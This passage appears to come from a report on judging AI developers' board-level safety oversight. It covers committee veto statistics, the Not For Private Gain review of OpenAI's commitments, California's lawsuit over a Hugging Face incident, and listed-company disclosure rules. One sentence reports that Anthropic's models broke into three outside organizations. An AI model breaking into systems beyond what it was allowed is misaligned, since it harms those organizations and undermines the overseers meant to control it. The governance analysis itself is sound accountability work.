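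To check whether oversight covers all the company's models, the assessor should choose which ones to examine from its computing records, because a list supplied by managers may leave out the same models that their reports do. Drills should take place at inconvenient times. For example, someone sends Larkfield's duty staff a fake alert about a harmless test run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then records how long they take to stop the run and whether any committee member answers the phone.

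Access to this evidence depends on a person's position. A new director has the strongest claim, since Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. Regulators can demand documents. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Investors and journalists mostly depend on filings, court records and people who have left the companies.

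Outside evaluators may become another source. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as groups that will work inside the company. Its protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. A journalist could ask each group whether a director has ever spoken to it without a manager present.

### When a committee rarely says no

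The number of releases a committee has vetoed doesn't show whether its oversight works. If it has blocked few, managers may have learned to prepare well for its reviews, or the committee may approve whatever they send.

Suppose two companies each send their committees six top-tier files a year. At the first, 5% of files contain a serious flaw, and the committee catches every one. At the second, 30% do, and the committee catches one in six of them. Both committees reject 5% of files, or roughly one every three years, but the second approves an average of 1.5 flawed releases a year, while the first approves none.

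Problems found after approval are better evidence of whether oversight works than vetoes are, although some take years to appear. Internal auditors can test a committee sooner by planting a flaw in a practice file, such as a test that leaves out the coding agent. If they do this three times, a committee that catches one flaw in six has about a 0.5% chance of catching all three, while one that catches nine in ten has a 73% chance. The exercise will only measure how well directors proofread unless the planted flaws resemble real ones.

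Informal influence also lowers the count, because a hard question from a committee may lead managers to spend three weeks fixing a problem before anyone votes. Zico Kolter testified that questions from OpenAI's committee had delayed models in this way, and that nobody had pushed back. That could mean managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Knowing how long each delay lasted and what it cost would help show which.

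Even a pause in training that sets a company back competitively may be weak evidence that its board's oversight works. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that "we paused training" in September "at a real competitive cost", but "we" could mean managers, directors or both. Minutes from before the pause would show who made the decision.

### The Not For Private Gain review

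The fullest public attempt to judge a developer's board is the review of OpenAI that Not For Private Gain published in early September 2026. Its five authors, who work at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, compared 20 commitments from OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware with company posts, court testimony and press reports.

| Rating | Number of commitments | Example |
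|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The safety committee can require changes or halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a contractual right to approve company actions |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety matters |
| Uncertain | 1 | The company's board has three committees made up of independent directors |
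| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI publishes a yearly report on its mission |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the authors saw no sign of a breach and could not check further. They could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. Someone defending OpenAI could add the presumed cases and claim compliance with 13 out of 20.

The paper credits OpenAI with the delays that Kolter described, with pausing some work on Astra, and with recognizing that its *Preparedness Framework* needed an update. Its main criticisms concern the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's weaker second framework, the apparent lack of oversight staff, and the overlap between the two boards. Much of the information needed for the review was secret, including the contract that defines the committee's approval right, the conflict-of-interest policy, any record of what the committee knew before July, and when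 and why the committee had delayed models.

Some of the paper's ratings are debatable. The paper accepts that OpenAI meets a narrow definition of a majority-independent board, since Sam Altman is the only manager on it, but still rates that commitment potentially noncompliant because of other directors' business ties. The agreements let the company's board decide whether such ties matter, so this is more a criticism of the agreements than evidence of a breach.

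The authors are also critics of the restructuring, which they call "a major loss for the public". They may interpret ambiguous facts against OpenAI, although they do report evidence in its favor. Their documents are public, so readers can check most of the ratings.

The review faulted OpenAI for not having named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to that role on September 9, days after the review appeared and about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the timing was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The review probably didn't prompt the appointment, since companies rarely recruit a director in a few days.

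### OpenAI's report on its mission

OpenAI's agreements also require it to publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one. It could argue that a report on its first year can reasonably come out some weeks after the year ends, but the delay leaves the public without the main document it was promised.

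OpenAI's forthcoming report may not answer the important questions. Alnoor Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report. OpenAI could devote most of the report to its charitable grants, which it already discusses more readily than its oversight. Fortune (2026) also counted six changes to the wording of OpenAI's mission in nine annual tax filings. A useful report would include measures that readers could compare from year to year, even if that wording changes again.

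Not For Private Gain lists eight topics the report should cover, including how directors handle their duties to two boards, whether the nonprofit has its own lawyer, how the company decides that a director is independent, and whether the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a stock-market listing. OpenAI could address all of these without revealing anything about its models. It could also publish the number of reviews, holds and required changes for each model line.

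Neither OpenAI nor the two attorneys general appear to have answered the review publicly. The attorneys general may already know more than the reviewers do. Not For Private Gain explained in 2025 that members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, and that senior company executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly. Neither side has published what they discuss.

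### California's lawsuit

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). By May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, charitable and civic groups was asking him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

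On November 16, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face incident. He called the incident the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A company spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single OpenAI out for a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

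The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. A win on those grounds wouldn't by itself establish whether OpenAI's directors considered only the mission, as they had promised. But the suit could produce the best evidence on that question, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over minutes and make directors testify. Voluntary cooperation seems to have produced little so far. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's response to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

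### What Anthropic must now disclose

Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much, though listed companies have to publish more. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), for example, gives figures that Anthropic itself reported for the third quarter of 2026: revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's figures, about $10 billion in revenue and a $10.9 billion operating loss, came from the press. Such figures help outsiders judge how much financial pressure directors are under when they consider a delay.

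US securities rules also require a listed company to describe each year how its directors oversee risk, how they learn about cybersecurity risks, and how often the board met. The company must name any director who missed more than a quarter of the meetings. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations or policies, and executives know this, the company generally has four business days to disclose the disagreement. It must also file any letter the director wrote about it. A safety-minded director at Anthropic can therefore warn the public by resigning, an option that a director of a private company might lack.

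Disclosure rules for listed companies exist for investors, so they leave out much of what a safety assessor needs. A listed company has to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organizations might not have been material to a company worth about $2 trillion. The rules don't require Anthropic to publish its safety committee's minutes, holds or charter. Its first annual report as a listed company, probably due in early 2027, could describe the committee in a single paragraph.

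Listed companies must also disclose many of their deals with businesses in which their directors or executives have a stake. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the Musk lawsuit revealed such a deal at OpenAI, a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras stock, and D'Angelo is believed to sit on the safety committee. Even a listed company might not have had to disclose the contract, because the rules usually exempt a deal if the company's insiders together own less than 10% of the other business and have no other interest in it. OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing in June but now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

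### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C.

Those overall grades are a poor measure of boards because they combine governance with subjects such as risk assessment and current harms. They also predate the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's listing. The experts worked from public documents and a survey that some companies didn't complete, so a company could score well for publishing a good policy that its directors ignore, or score badly because it kept a working system secret.

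Ratings based on similar documents can also disagree. In the 2025 study of twelve developers' safety frameworks, OpenAI scored far above Anthropic on board-level risk oversight, although the two companies received the same overall grade in the index. The study covered a narrower question, so it is more useful for judging boards. It helps to check the answers behind a grade before comparing companies.

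### An outside body with binding decisions

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI developers to let an outside body overrule them. Meta announced the board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* proposes a body with funding that an AI company can't take back and members from around the world, who would serve fixed terms that the company can't cut short without cause. The body would publish its reasons, and the company would have to obey its binding decisions and respond publicly to its advice.

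The body would also need standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Meta's board applies the company's own rules and international human rights law. An AI developer's body could apply the developer's published commitments, such as Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for Claude. Yoshino and Lemos complain that nobody can enforce the constitution. They also criticized Anthropic for keeping its trust agreement secret, but the company has since filed the agreement with its prospectus.

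Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but the board has an interest in reporting a high figure. The record shows that a large company can accept an outsider's orders for years, though not how much of a burden those orders were, because a binding decision usually concerns whether a particular post stays up.

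Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post, but it can only advise on larger questions. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced an end to its fact-checking program in the United States. The board later criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily but could not reverse them. Blocking a new flagship model would be more like reversing those changes than restoring a post, and no developer has given an outside body that power over its releases.

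Speed is another difficulty. The Oversight Board can take up to 90 days to decide an ordinary case, although it can decide urgent ones in as little as 48 hours. An outside body working at the ordinary pace could judge a model only after its release. Larkfield could give such a body the narrower job of choosing several releases from the computing records once a year and ruling on whether the company had met its own conditions. If the company hadn't, the body could order it to restrict the model until it had. The body would need people who can read test results, and would have to compete with the developers to hire them.
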